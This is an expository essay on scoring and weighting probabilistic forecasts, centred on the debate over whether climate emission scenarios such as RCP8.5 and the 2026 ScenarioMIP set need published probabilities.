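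A set of probabilities may also fail to narrow as evidence comes in. Evidence that is ten times as probable if a claim is true as if it is false multiplies the odds on the claim by ten. This turns 10% into 53% and 80% into 98%, so a range of 10% to 80% moves up and narrows. But total ignorance seems to call for a range that includes every probability between 0 and 1, and that range never narrows. For any figure, however low, some probability in the range started low enough that the evidence raises it only to that figure.

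Planners seldom know that little. They can update a range of 10% to 40% as evidence comes in, and they can use it to make any decision that would be the same at both ends. But they have to defend two numbers, and may not have the evidence to justify stopping at 40% rather than 45%. For many purposes, a best guess with a range around it seems a fair compromise, because readers get a number they can score later and a warning about how uncertain it is.

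### How to score a forecast

The Brier score is the squared distance between a forecast and what happened:

(f – x)²,

where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is –ln f if the event happens and –ln(1 – f) if it doesn't. Lower is better for both.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it doesn't | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, it doesn't |
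|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Both rules are "proper", meaning that a forecaster expects her best score when she states what she really believes. For the Brier score, this takes one line of algebra. If she believes the probability is p but states f, the score she expects is

p(f – 1)² + (1 – p)f² = (f – p)² + p(1 – p).

Only the first part depends on what she states, and it is smallest when f equals p. The rules differ most at the extremes. Someone who gives zero probability to an event that happens gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, but an infinitely bad logarithmic score.

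A single score is weak evidence of skill. Suppose one person gives an event a 70% chance and another gives it 50%. If it happens, the evidence favours the first person by only 0.7/0.5, or 1.4 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the second by 0.5/0.3, or about 1.7 to 1.

Suppose that 70% is in fact the right figure, and that the two people go on forecasting similar events at 70% and 50%. Each event that happens multiplies the odds in favour of the first forecaster by 1.4, and each one that doesn't multiplies them by 0.6. Logarithms turn the multiplying into adding, so the average gain per event is

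0.7 × ln 1.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.6 ≈ 0.0823.

Odds of 20 to 1 require a total of ln 20, or about 3.00. Dividing 3.00 by 0.0823 gives about 36 independent events. Even with 36 events, the odds depend on luck. If 25 happen, the odds are about 16 to 1, but if only 22 happen, they are barely better than even. The chance of 22 or fewer happening is roughly one in six.

A scenario set will never supply 36 independent tests of its weights. It has one outcome, and the steps within each scenario usually share causes, so ten correct steps may be little more evidence than one correct guess about the cause. But a single event can be strong evidence when forecasts are far apart. If one forecaster gives it a 95% chance and another gives it 5%, its occurrence shifts the odds on which forecaster is right by a factor of 19. One surprise can therefore discredit a weight near zero, but it can't show whether another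 scenario deserved 20% or 30%.

### What else can be checked

The most obvious substitute for checking a one-off forecast is checking the forecaster's record on other questions. If she has said "70%" a few hundred times, anyone can see whether about 70% of those events happened. But calibration alone isn't enough. If 12% of the countries on a list will acquire nuclear weapons, someone who says 12% for every country is perfectly calibrated but hasn't identified which countries are more likely to acquire them. A good record also shows that the forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones.

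Her questions must be precise enough to score. According to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, vague wording makes many old long-range forecasts hard or impossible to judge. Even a precise forecast sometimes can't be scored because nobody reliably collects the necessary data any more.

Some long-range claims can be shown to be inconsistent without waiting for the outcome. A person who thinks a war has a 1% chance of starting each year, independently of the other years, should put the chance of at least one in a century at 1 – 0.99^100, or about 63%. If she says 5%, at least one of her figures doesn't express what she believes.

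Long-range claims also have implications that can be checked earlier. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored judgements from 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. They also imagine two people in 1997 who both put the chance of a nuclear-armed North Korea by 2007 at 18%. One gives the regime a 20% chance of surviving and, if it does, a 90% chance of getting the bomb. The other gives it a 90% chance of surviving and, if it does, a 20% chance of getting the bomb.

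North Korea's regime survived, and it tested a bomb in 2006. The survival favours the second person by 4.5 to 1, and the test favours the first by the same amount, so the final outcome doesn't show whose forecast was better. Someone who had asked for the separate figures would know which event had badly surprised each person.

When forecasts can't be checked against outcomes, debate may not resolve much of the disagreement between forecasters. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had specialists and generalists with strong forecasting records debate threats to humanity for four months. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. Both groups had incentives to share their best arguments, yet neither changed the other's views much.

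### What rounding loses

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", which he took to mean good odds. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) asked whether a figure like the omitted 30% holds real information or only looks precise.

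Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament run for an American intelligence agency. The 380 yes-or-no questions were about topics such as elections, economic growth and nuclear tests. The researchers rounded each forecast to the middle of a broad category, as if the forecaster had used a phrase instead of a number, and measured how much worse the Brier scores became. The table gives the average increase in error. "Superforecasters" are people who finished a tournament year in the top 2%.

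| Forecasters | Seven official intelligence phrases | Three confidence levels | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Sorting the superforecasters' estimates into two categories increased their error on the median question by 142%, partly because their original errors were so small. Using seven well-defined phrases barely increased most people's errors, so the study is a strong argument against very coarse categories but only a weak one against a careful verbal scale. The average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 categories. Forecasters who had an hour's training or worked in a team tended to make finer distinctions, while education and numeracy made little difference after the researchers controlled for forecasting skill.

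Planners who only sort futures into plausible and implausible also use two categories, although their dividing line is far below 50%. But people made these forecasts an average of 76 days before the questions closed. The result held for the shorter and longer periods within the data, and Friedman and colleagues say it can't be extended to forecasts over several years. They also didn't test what happens when people think in words, since everyone in the tournament gave numbers. The study supports putting exact probabilities on the near-term events that a scenario predicts, but it doesn't show that anyone can tell a 25% scenario from a 35% one over thirty years.

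### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

Tetlock and colleagues studied forecasts closer to the time scale of scenarios, but with far less data. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power. The 1997 forecasts also covered the chance of each of 40 possible border changes or secessions. These are the Brier scores for the 25-year forecasts.

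| Forecast by | New nuclear powers | Border changes |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the subject | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| The true overall frequency, given to every case | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| "No change" in every case | 0.12 | 0.23 |

Both groups beat the simple rules, including one that used a frequency nobody could have known in advance. Specialists in nuclear proliferation gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, while the other group gave 52% and 13%. Specialist knowledge of borders gave no advantage. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the physics and engineering of bomb-making give forecasters firmer principles than the politics of secession does.

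This is evidence against the claim that nobody can say anything useful about events decades away. But the test favoured the forecasters, as the researchers admit. They deliberately chose subjects in which change was rare but not unheard of, and the period turned out to be calm. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and used a scale with steps of 10 percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero.

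The nuclear result also depends on only three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Hundreds of separate forecasts can't make up for that, because they all concern the same few events. In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the chance of a nuclear war within ten years at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. The specialists scored better because no war came, but a single war before 2007 would have reversed the ranking. Either way there is only one outcome to judge by, so nobody will ever know whether the true risk in those years was 5% a year or a billion times smaller.

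Questions about borders and bombs were also simpler than scenarios, because each concerned one event and was worded so that the researchers could later decide whether it had happened. A scenario's weight depends on how its events are related. A forecaster could be well calibrated on carbon taxes and on renewable subsidies but badly misjudge how often they occur together. To test that, she would also have to publish conditional probabilities, such as the chance of higher subsidies if carbon taxes rise, and readers could score only those whose conditions came true.

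## Why are climate emission scenarios published without probabilities?

Climate scientists publish many conditional probabilities, such as how likely the world is to warm by more than 2°C if it follows a given course of emissions. But they usually don't say how likely the world is to follow that course.

Researchers first agree on a storyline, for example that governments abandon their present climate policies. Teams of modellers then use integrated assessment models, which are computer models of the economy and energy system, to turn the storyline into yearly figures for emissions and land use. Climate scientists feed those figures into climate models. As part of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), modelling centres around the world run the same scenarios so that they can compare results. ScenarioMIP, a project within CMIP, designs the scenarios.

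Each scenario leads to a range of warming because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases. Past temperatures help narrow this down. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) shows a probability distribution for that response, which two scientists derived by simulating temperature changes since 1856.

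Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, expect their new scenarios to lead to warming of between about 1.5°C and almost 3.5°C by 2100. But the temperature band they draw for each scenario runs only from the 33rd to the 67th percentile, so about a third of the model's results are hotter than the band even when emissions follow the scenario exactly. Warming could still exceed 4°C under the highest scenario, according to *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from the IAM Consortium, a network of modelling teams.

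To get an overall probability of, say, more than 3°C of warming, someone has to multiply the chance under each scenario by that scenario's weight and add up the results:

P(more than 3°C) = sum over scenarios of P(scenario) × P(more than 3°C given the scenario).

The climate models supply the second factor. The table shows how the result changes when two people supply different versions of the first factor. All the figures are invented, and the three scenarios stand for regions that together cover every possible future.

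| Scenario | Chance of more than 3°C | First person's weight | Second person's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| High emissions | 80% | 10% | 40% |
| Medium emissions | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| Low emissions | 2% | 30% | 20% |
| Overall chance of more than 3°C | | 27% | 44% |

Without any weights, all that a reader can conclude is that the chance lies somewhere between 2% and 80%.

### The dispute over the scenarios of 2000

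The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* contained 40 scenarios, which six modelling teams built from four storylines. In A1, the world economy grows very fast and regions become more alike. In A2, regions remain largely separate and population keeps rising. B1 has the same population as A1 but shifts towards services and clean technology, and B2 relies on local solutions. None of the scenarios included new climate policies.

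The IPCC called all 40 scenarios "equally valid with no assigned probabilities of occurrence". It also chose one "marker" scenario to illustrate each storyline and said that the markers were no more or less likely than the others, which, read literally, is a comparison of probabilities. But if readers weighted the scenarios equally, the resulting probabilities would depend on what they counted. The report sorted its scenarios into six groups, three of them within the A1 storyline, so equal weights on the groups give A1 a 50% chance, while equal weights on the four storylines give it 25%. Counting single scenarios would be no better, because 26 of the 40 used common assumptions about population and economic growth, and the IPCC warned that scenarios within a family were not independent of each other.

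Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected in *Nature* in 2001 and asked for probabilities. He set out his reasoning again in *Climate Change* (Schneider, 2006). He argued that risk is probability multiplied by consequence, so scientists should estimate both what can happen and how likely it is, and policymakers should then judge which risks are acceptable. On this view, the IPCC had left out half of the scientists' job by not estimating the probabilities.

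Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the IPCC's scenarios, answered in *Nature* that July with *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. They also thought that probabilities, as natural scientists use them, did not suit scenarios of society.

Schneider returned to the subject in 2002. The IPCC's 2007 assessment summarises his argument that if experts don't supply probabilities, decision-makers will make up their own, without the techniques experts can use to control known biases. The claim that decision-makers will make up their own is convincing, since managers who receive scenarios without probabilities do choose favourites. The claim about controlling biases is harder to establish. Good methods of questioning experts may reduce some biases, but nobody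 has a scored record of forecasting emissions a century ahead.

Grübler and Nakicenovic's advice to study every outcome doesn't conflict with Schneider's request for probabilities, because researchers can study a scenario they think improbable. Grübler and Nakicenovic needed another reason to leave the probabilities out, and defenders of unweighted scenarios have offered several.

### No repeated trials, and drivers that move together

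One of the scenario developers' reasons for omitting probabilities was that natural scientists get probabilities from repeated experiments, which nobody can run on the world's future. This frequency view of probability rules out more than they wanted, because the climate of 2100 will also happen only once. Yet climate scientists publish the probability that a given course of emissions will produce 3°C of warming.

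Schneider accepts that all probabilities about the future are partly subjective, including those from climate models. Scientists can check a climate model against the cooling that follows a volcanic eruption, and an economic model against the effect of a price shock on oil consumption. Neither comparison tests the whole system under the conditions of 2100.

There is still a difference of degree, because carbon dioxide will trap heat in 2100 by the same physics as today, whereas the economy may work quite differently. Lempert and colleagues similarly say that the forces behind emissions may change over time. That is a good reason to spread the probabilities widely, but not to leave them out.

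Grübler and Nakicenovic also objected that the drivers of emissions depend on one another, so a forecaster can't combine them freely. Low fertility, for instance, seldom goes with high infant mortality. To see what this does to a probability, take the identity that Schneider borrows from the Japanese energy economist Yoichi Kaya:

CO₂ emissions = population × (GDP ÷ population) × (energy ÷ GDP) × (CO₂ ÷ energy).

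Suppose, again with invented figures, that population stays constant and that income per person will either double or quadruple by 2100, with a 50% chance of each. Emissions per pound of income, which combine the last two factors, will fall to either a half or a quarter of their current level, also with a 50% chance of each. Total emissions double only if income quadruples and emissions per pound halve. If the two are independent, the chance of that is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. But as Schneider points out, a richer society has more money to spend on saving energy and replacing fossil fuels. If there is an 80% chance that emissions per pound fall to a quarter when income quadruples, the chance that total emissions double is only 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%.

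A forecaster who ignores the links between developments can be badly wrong. Forecasters can account for these links by estimating conditional probabilities, such as the chance of clean energy given high incomes. Scenario writers already make rough judgements of this kind, because to judge whether a story is coherent, they have to ask which developments tend to go together.

### Disagreement and diplomacy

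Van Vuuren and colleagues give a more modest reason why ScenarioMIP gives no probabilities, which is that probabilistic emissions projections require choices of method and subjective judgements that climate researchers don't widely share. They still call such studies valuable, and mention three recent attempts.

The IPCC's authors had the same difficulty. Schneider wrote in *The worst-case scenario* (2009) that they had been unable to agree on which of their scenarios was most probable.

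A body that can publish only what its members agree on cannot publish a single set of weights when they disagree, but it could publish the spread of their estimates. If twelve specialists gave a high-emission scenario probabilities from 2% to 25%, a reader would learn that they all think it unlikely but none dismisses it, which is more than she would learn from the word "plausible".

Van Vuuren and colleagues say that judging plausibility is also subjective, yet they do it for all their scenarios, so subjectivity alone can't be the obstacle to assigning probabilities either. The advantage of "plausible" is that people can agree on it more easily than on a probability.

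Diplomacy is probably another reason. The IPCC's members are governments, and they approve its summaries line by line. Giving a probability to a scenario in which countries drop their climate policies would mean forecasting how those governments will behave, which an intergovernmental body would understandably avoid. A university or an insurance company could still publish an estimate. Diplomacy also can't be the whole explanation, because ScenarioMIP leaves out probabilities too, and it belongs to the World Climate Research Programme, not the IPCC.

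### Can someone predict her own decision?

Climate emission scenarios are published without probabilities partly because emissions depend on human choices, and some of the people who will make those choices read the scenarios. If an energy minister is deciding whether to close her country's coal plants by 2035, telling her there is a 30% chance she will close them doesn't help her decide.

The American philosopher Isaac Levi made the much stronger claim that deliberation crowds out prediction. He argued that while a person is choosing between options, she can't coherently assign probabilities to choosing each one.

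One argument that the minister has no degree of confidence about her own decision uses the betting definition of belief. Suppose someone offers her a ticket that pays £1 if she closes the plants. If she has no strong preference between closing and keeping them, she should buy the ticket at any price below £1, close the plants and collect the £1. If she cares a great deal about the plants, she will decide on the merits and buy the ticket only if she has settled on closure. Either way, the price she would pay reflects what she wants to do and what she stands to win, not a degree of confidence such as 30%.

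Levi and others also argued that the probability would be useless to her. To decide, she compares the expected value of each option:

value of closing = sum over outcomes of P(outcome given closing) × value of outcome,

and the same for keeping the plants open. The chance that she will close them appears in neither sum.

Wlodek Rabinowicz examined both arguments in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) and concluded that people can predict their own choices while they deliberate. Alan Hájek, who came up with the Czech Book, defended the same conclusion in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016).

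The weak point of the betting argument is that the ticket gives the minister a new reason to close the plants, and so changes the belief it is supposed to measure. The minister may still have a degree of belief about whether the plants will close, even though this bet can't reveal it.

Other people can certainly assign a probability to her decision. Her deputy, who has watched her for years, may be 90% sure that she will close the plants. She knows everything about herself that the deputy knows. It would be strange if she could share the deputy's opinion on Monday, had to give it up when she began to deliberate on Tuesday, and could have an opinion again only after she had decided.

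A probability that is useless for one decision may help with another. Suppose the minister must also decide today whether to train engineers for wind farms that the country will need only if the plants close. The chance that they will close matters a great deal to that decision, and to everyone else who has to plan around what she decides.

These replies seem right about whether the probability exists. Levi's position is still good practical advice, because a decision-maker shouldn't treat a forecast of her own conduct as a fact about the world. If the minister hears that her country has only a 10% chance of meeting its climate target, she may take that as a reason not to try, even though the forecaster's estimate was low partly because he expected her not to.

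### When publishing the number changes it

A separate problem arises even if nobody is predicting her own choices. Governments that read that low emissions are likely may relax, which makes low emissions less likely. A forecaster can allow for this if she knows how readers will respond. Suppose that publishing a probability p for a low-emission future makes its true probability

0.5 – 0.4p.

If she publishes 50%, complacency brings the true figure down to 30%. If she then publishes 30%, the true figure rises to 38%. A published figure of about 36% stays correct, because it solves p = 0.5 – 0.4p. Such a number always exists if the true probability changes without sudden jumps as the published one changes.

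In practice, nobody knows enough to calculate how people will respond to a forecast, so their response could make it wrong. But a scenario published without a probability can also change what people do. A vivid account of a very hot world may frighten voters into demanding emission cuts, or persuade them that cuts are hopeless.

### Whose choice are the world's emissions?

Levi's claim covers only a choice that an agent is making now. Suppose a coastal city that produces 0.1% of the world's emissions is deciding how high to build a sea wall. Even cutting its emissions to zero would barely change the world total, so the city's engineers can treat the course of world emissions as outside the city's control and give it a probability without predicting their own actions. The same is true for a pension fund assessing whether a coal mine will still have customers in 2045.

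If a large country produces a quarter of the world's emissions, its own policy noticeably affects the total, and other countries may follow its example. Its ministers can therefore weight the scenarios separately for each policy they are considering. The following figures are invented.

| The country's policy | Low world emissions | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep cuts | 35% | 50% | 15% |
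| No new cuts | 10% | 55% | 35% |

Each row is a conditional projection that includes probabilities, but the table does not estimate how likely the country is to choose either policy. Even someone who fully accepts Levi's claim can use the table. Ministers can see from it how much their decision could change the odds, which a single set of weights would hide.

Each government negotiating climate policy has to guess what the others will do, and much of this century's carbon dioxide will come from decisions by people who are not yet in office. World emissions would be entirely a matter of choice only if all governments decided together and could bind their successors, as well as the companies and households whose behaviour they influence.

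The human-choice argument was also weaker than it looked in 2001. The IPCC had excluded new climate policies from its 40 scenarios, so it did not need to assign a probability to the decision that most of its readers faced. It could have offered weights conditional on governments introducing no such policies. Those weights would still have required forecasts of human behaviour, such as how many children people have and which technologies companies develop, but few readers of an IPCC report were making decisions about the world's birth rate.

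### The scenarios of 2026

The newest set does include climate policy. ScenarioMIP has designed seven scenarios and named them after their emissions.

| Scenario | What happens to emissions |
|---|---|
| High | As high as plausible, after governments roll back climate policies |
| High-to-Low | Follow roughly the High path until the second half of the century, then fall to net zero CO₂ by 2100 |
| Medium | Follow from policies frozen as they stood in 2025 |
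| Medium-to-Low | Stay medium until 2040, then fall gradually to net zero CO₂ by 2100 |
| Low | Fall far enough to make warming likely to stay below 2°C |
| Very Low | Fall fast enough to limit warming to 1.5°C in 2100, exceeding it as little as plausible on the way |
| Low-to-Negative | Start their rapid fall later than in Very Low, then go below zero to bring warming back to 1.5°C |

Governments' choices account for much of the difference between these paths, so the human-choice argument would apply more strongly here than it did in 2001. Van Vuuren and colleagues instead attribute the missing probabilities to a lack of shared methods and judgements.

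A box in their paper defines a likely scenario as one with a relatively high probability, given current trends and common expectations. A plausible scenario covers a range of outcomes with a "non-negligible" likelihood. They set no numerical threshold, but call a scenario implausible if its likelihood is too low to be relevant to the project's purposes. One way to judge this is to ask whether a chain of causes that fits current scientific understanding could lead to the outcome. For scenarios with strong climate policy, they also suggest borrowing tests of feasibility, meaning whether people could carry out the necessary actions under realistic assumptions.

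The threshold for calling a scenario plausible depends on its purpose, so the word doesn't measure probability alone. A 1% chance of extreme warming may be negligible to someone planning next decade's electricity supply but highly relevant to someone designing a nuclear waste store. When a reviewer asked why the set needed a new high scenario, Van Vuuren replied that researchers who study the impacts of climate change had asked for one with as much warming as was plausible. They wanted to use it to investigate severe risks, and a scenario doesn't have to be likely to be useful for that.

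### Is "plausible" already a weight?

ScenarioMIP publishes no probabilities, but Van Vuuren and colleagues make several judgements about likelihood in its paper. They treat every scenario in the set as having a non-negligible chance, and they judge some futures outside the set implausible, including the highest emissions in the previous round of scenarios. They also expect people to consider the High and Very Low scenarios less likely than those between them, because both require assumptions at the edge of what is plausible.

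Together these judgements form a coarse weighting, and it has numerical consequences. Suppose that each scenario stands for a region of similar futures, that the regions don't overlap, and that High is less likely than each of the five scenarios other than Very Low. If High has a weight of h, then High and those five together must weigh more than 6h. The total can't exceed 1, so

h < 1/6,

or about 17%. The same reasoning applies to Very Low. Anyone who gave all seven scenarios equal weights would therefore contradict the designers' own expectation, even though each weight would be only about 14%, because the extremes would be exactly as likely as the rest.

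The designers haven't defined the boundaries between scenarios that this calculation needs. High and High-to-Low follow roughly the same path for decades, so a planner who cares about 2045 would have to treat them as one scenario, whose weight might well be more than 17%.

In every scenario in the set, the modellers also assume that climate change does no damage to the economy or to people's lives, because other researchers will use the results to calculate that damage. Van Vuuren and colleagues say that this matters most for the scenarios with the most warming. "High is plausible" therefore means that High would be plausible if heat, floods and crop failures did no harm. In the real world, such damage might slow economic growth and reduce emissions, or make people demand stricter policies. A planner who wanted a weight for High would have to adjust for these effects.

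Van Vuuren and colleagues leave likelihood for others to study once the final emission figures are available. This is reasonable, since people can better judge a scenario's likelihood when they can see its numbers. But an engineer who has to decide sooner may need more than a ranking. Suppose that raising a flood barrier costs £50 million and would prevent £1 billion of damage, but only if emissions follow the High scenario. On expected cost alone, raising it is worthwhile if that scenario has a probability above 5%. Knowing only that the probability is below 17% doesn't tell her whether to raise it.

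## What happened when emission scenarios were weighted, and when they were not?

In 2011 climate researchers developed four standard emission pathways. Nobody published a probability for the highest, RCP8.5, which became the most disputed scenario in climate science. The 8.5 is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases would trap in 2100. To reach that level, the modellers assumed that global CO₂ emissions would triple and coal use would grow fivefold.

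The modellers meant RCP8.5 as an extreme. According to Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5* (2026), it stood at about the 90th percentile of the baseline scenarios then available, in which governments make no further effort to limit climate change. Global emissions had grown by 30% in a decade and clean energy was expensive, so a century of rising fossil fuel use did not seem far-fetched. But some baselines had emissions as low as those of RCP4.5, the second-lowest of the four pathways.

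### How a worst case became "business as usual"

Many people nevertheless called RCP8.5 "business as usual". Hausfather and colleagues partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who built the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. The phrase is also ambiguous. It fairly describes RCP8.5 if it means a world without climate policy, but not if it means the future people should expect if governments do nothing.

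*RCP8.5 is Officially Dead* (Pielke, 2026) quotes a 2021 statement by Chris Field, a former co-chair of an IPCC working group, and Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences. They wrote that people had long described RCP8.5 as a "business-as-usual" pathway with no climate policies, and that this description "remains 100% accurate". A reader who didn't know about the lower baselines could easily conclude that a world without climate policy would warm by nearly 5°C.

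In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for RCP8.5, a scenario in which people turn coal into vehicle fuel after oil runs short. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* in 2020 that researchers should stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. They thought such high emissions were becoming less plausible every year, because clean energy was getting cheaper and coal use had stopped growing. By then RCP8.5 was nine years old, and modellers had carried its emissions into a successor, SSP5-8.5.

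A probability might not have prevented the confusion. RCP8.5 was already clearly described as a "very high baseline emission scenario", as quoted in Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, and people who overlooked those words might have overlooked a number too. But suppose the designers had added that emissions would be this high in only about 5% of futures without climate policy (an invented figure). Researchers could still have used RCP8.5 to study extreme heat, and a reviewer could have objected when they called the results the expected outcome of doing nothing.

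### The retirement of 2026

In April 2026 Van Vuuren and colleagues wrote that the emissions of SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible", citing the cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. Harvey (2026), in *The worst-case climate scenario is gone*, reports that the committee held workshops and asked modelling teams to explore different upper limits before deciding that the old scenario was too extreme to be useful to policymakers. Some of the scientists involved had expected a higher replacement.

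President Trump said that the United Nations had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The European Commission's *5 things you should know about climate scenarios* (2026) instead called the change a sign of "real progress in global climate action". Choosing between these readings requires knowing how likely RCP8.5 was originally. If it had a 40% chance in 2011 and has almost none today, the world has escaped a serious danger. If it had a 2% chance, we can infer little from its retirement about either progress or the quality of anyone's forecasts. The designers had never given a probability, so people could assume whichever one suited their argument.

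The new scenarios cover a much narrower range of warming than the previous set. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, an analysis for the website Carbon Brief, ran the new set's final emission figures and its predecessor's through the same simple climate model. The table shows warming in 2100 compared with 1850–1900.

| New scenario | Median warming | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
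| High | 3.3°C | 2.6–4.4°C |
| Medium | 2.9°C | 2.2–3.9°C |
| High-to-Low | 2.8°C | 2.1–4.0°C |
| Medium-to-Low | 2.3°C | 1.7–3.3°C |
| Low | 1.8°C | 1.3–2.7°C |
| Low-to-Negative | 1.7°C | 1.2–2.5°C |
| Very Low | 1.6°C | 1.1–2.5°C |

SSP5-8.5 gave 4.7°C in the same model. The top scenarios of the three previous generations all gave between 4.6°C and 4.9°C, so this is the first time the top of the range has fallen. Between 2024 and 2100, people emit about 3,820 billion tonnes of CO₂ in the High scenario, half as much as in SSP5-8.5.

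### How much of the fall was real?

Continuing today's policies would lead to about 1.7°C less warming than SSP5-8.5, the old baseline. Hausfather attributes roughly 0.7°C of this gap to progress in cutting emissions and the remaining 1°C to the baseline never having been very likely.

Hausfather and colleagues calculated the 0.7°C as the difference between two warming estimates. The baseline scenarios in a database that the IPCC published in 2022 led to about 3.5°C of warming on average, while current policies led to 2.8°C in the provisional version of the Medium scenario. They say that nobody can know where the world was really heading, but that the average baseline is a better guess than the highest one.

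It is probably a better guess, but averaging the baselines gives each the same weight. Someone who thought the world had been heading for 4°C would see 1.2°C of progress, and someone who thought 3.1°C would see 0.3°C. Two other estimates offer some support. Before the Paris Agreement of 2015, the International Energy Agency expected 3.5°C without further policy and Climate Action Tracker, a research group, expected 3.6°C. Climate Action Tracker's estimate for current policies has since fallen to 2.6°C, which would mean about 1°C of progress.

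Pielke welcomes the retirement of the old scenario but doesn't accept the explanation that cheap renewables or climate policy made it implausible. He says that tens of thousands of papers that used the highest scenarios, and the government regulations that incorporated them, rest on "a foundation of sand".

Pielke's criticism is fair for studies that presented the damage under RCP8.5 as what would happen without climate policy. It is less fair for a study of what 4°C of warming does to wheat, because that result doesn't depend on when, or whether, the world reaches 4°C. He also says that the old scenarios describe "impossible futures". That is stronger than what the committee decided, because a scenario it calls implausible can still have a small probability.

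Pielke thinks the new High scenario is implausible too. He and two colleagues had earlier judged that plausible scenarios reached at most about 6 watts per square metre in 2100, and he calculated 6.7 for High. He also calls its population assumptions "ridiculous". But his April analysis used provisional figures, in which fossil fuels and industry emitted 71 billion tonnes of CO₂ in 2100. The version published in September has 53 billion. The lower figure may answer part of his objection, and it probably helps explain why he found High only 0.9°C cooler than SSP5-8.5, while Hausfather later found it 1.4°C cooler.

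Hausfather told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the complaint about "business as usual" was "a reasonable criticism". He and his colleagues agree with Pielke that RCP8.5 was never likely, but they disagree with him about progress. They think emissions could well have doubled this century and that the world is no longer on course for that. They also warn that very high warming remains possible. In the High scenario, the world gets about as hot by 2150 as it would have by 2100 under RCP8.5.

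The new set's designers have tried to prevent another misunderstanding with written warnings rather than probabilities. They write that High is not a "business-as-usual" scenario and that Medium should not be considered "most likely". Readers may still treat Medium as the most likely, because it is in the middle and follows current policies.

### Equal weights in 2001

Some researchers weighted emission scenarios long before RCP8.5 existed. *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming* (Wigley and Raper, 2001) was the earliest prominent attempt. The IPCC had just projected 1.4°C to 5.8°C of warming from 1990 to 2100 without climate policies, but had not said how likely any part of that range was.

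Wigley and Raper took 35 of the IPCC's emission scenarios and gave them equal weights. They also drew up probability distributions for how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, how much carbon the land and oceans absorb, how much air pollution cools the planet and how fast the oceans take up heat. They divided the first distribution into 25 equally likely parts and the other three into five parts each. Running their climate model for every combination took

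35 × 25 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 109,375 simulations.

The result was a 90% chance of warming between 1.7°C and 4.9°C, with a median of about 3.1°C. The chance of exceeding the IPCC's upper figure of 5.8°C was 0.6%.

The weakest assumption was the equal weighting. Wigley and Raper noted that the IPCC had not named a most likely scenario or assigned probabilities, and "therefore" assumed that all 35 were equally likely. That doesn't follow, since declining to rank the scenarios is different from ranking them equal. They said the assumption needed more investigation. Some of the high-emission scenarios, for example, implied so much ozone pollution that governments would probably have acted against it for reasons other than climate change. Because every scenario counted equally, the precise percentages depended on which ones the IPCC's modellers had happened to write.

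### Asking the people who build scenarios

Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2019), in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, asked specialists instead. Van Vuuren, a co-author, later led the team that published the 2026 scenarios without probabilities.

People who estimate the probability of several ranges directly tend to start by giving each range the same share, and their answers often add up to more than 100%. To avoid both problems, Ho and colleagues divided possible emissions in 2100 into six ranges and asked each expert to compare all 15 pairs, using a slider to show how much more likely one range was than the other. The researchers calculated a probability distribution from these ratios, which the expert could then correct. Few experts made more than minor changes.

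Three studies in 2016 and 2017 collected answers from 66 experts. The experts were asked to assume that climate policies would be mild at best, and the median of their central estimates for 2100 was 58 billion tonnes of CO₂ a year. They disagreed widely, and most clearly did not consider all the ranges equally likely. Only 5% had a central estimate within the range of emissions that modellers had produced for the SSP5 storyline, and nobody's was higher. That 5% does not measure how likely the experts thought such emissions were, since an expert whose central estimate was 60 billion tonnes might still have given 110 billion a 10% chance.

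The main weakness is that the experts all came from one field. In the largest study, two thirds had worked on the scenarios they were judging, and they could see a chart of those scenarios while they answered. A smaller group that didn't see the chart gave similar answers, but its members would have known the scenarios anyway. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the results may reflect "group-think". Some experts also refused to take part because they objected to putting probabilities on scenarios, so the sample leaves out people who might have said they had no idea.

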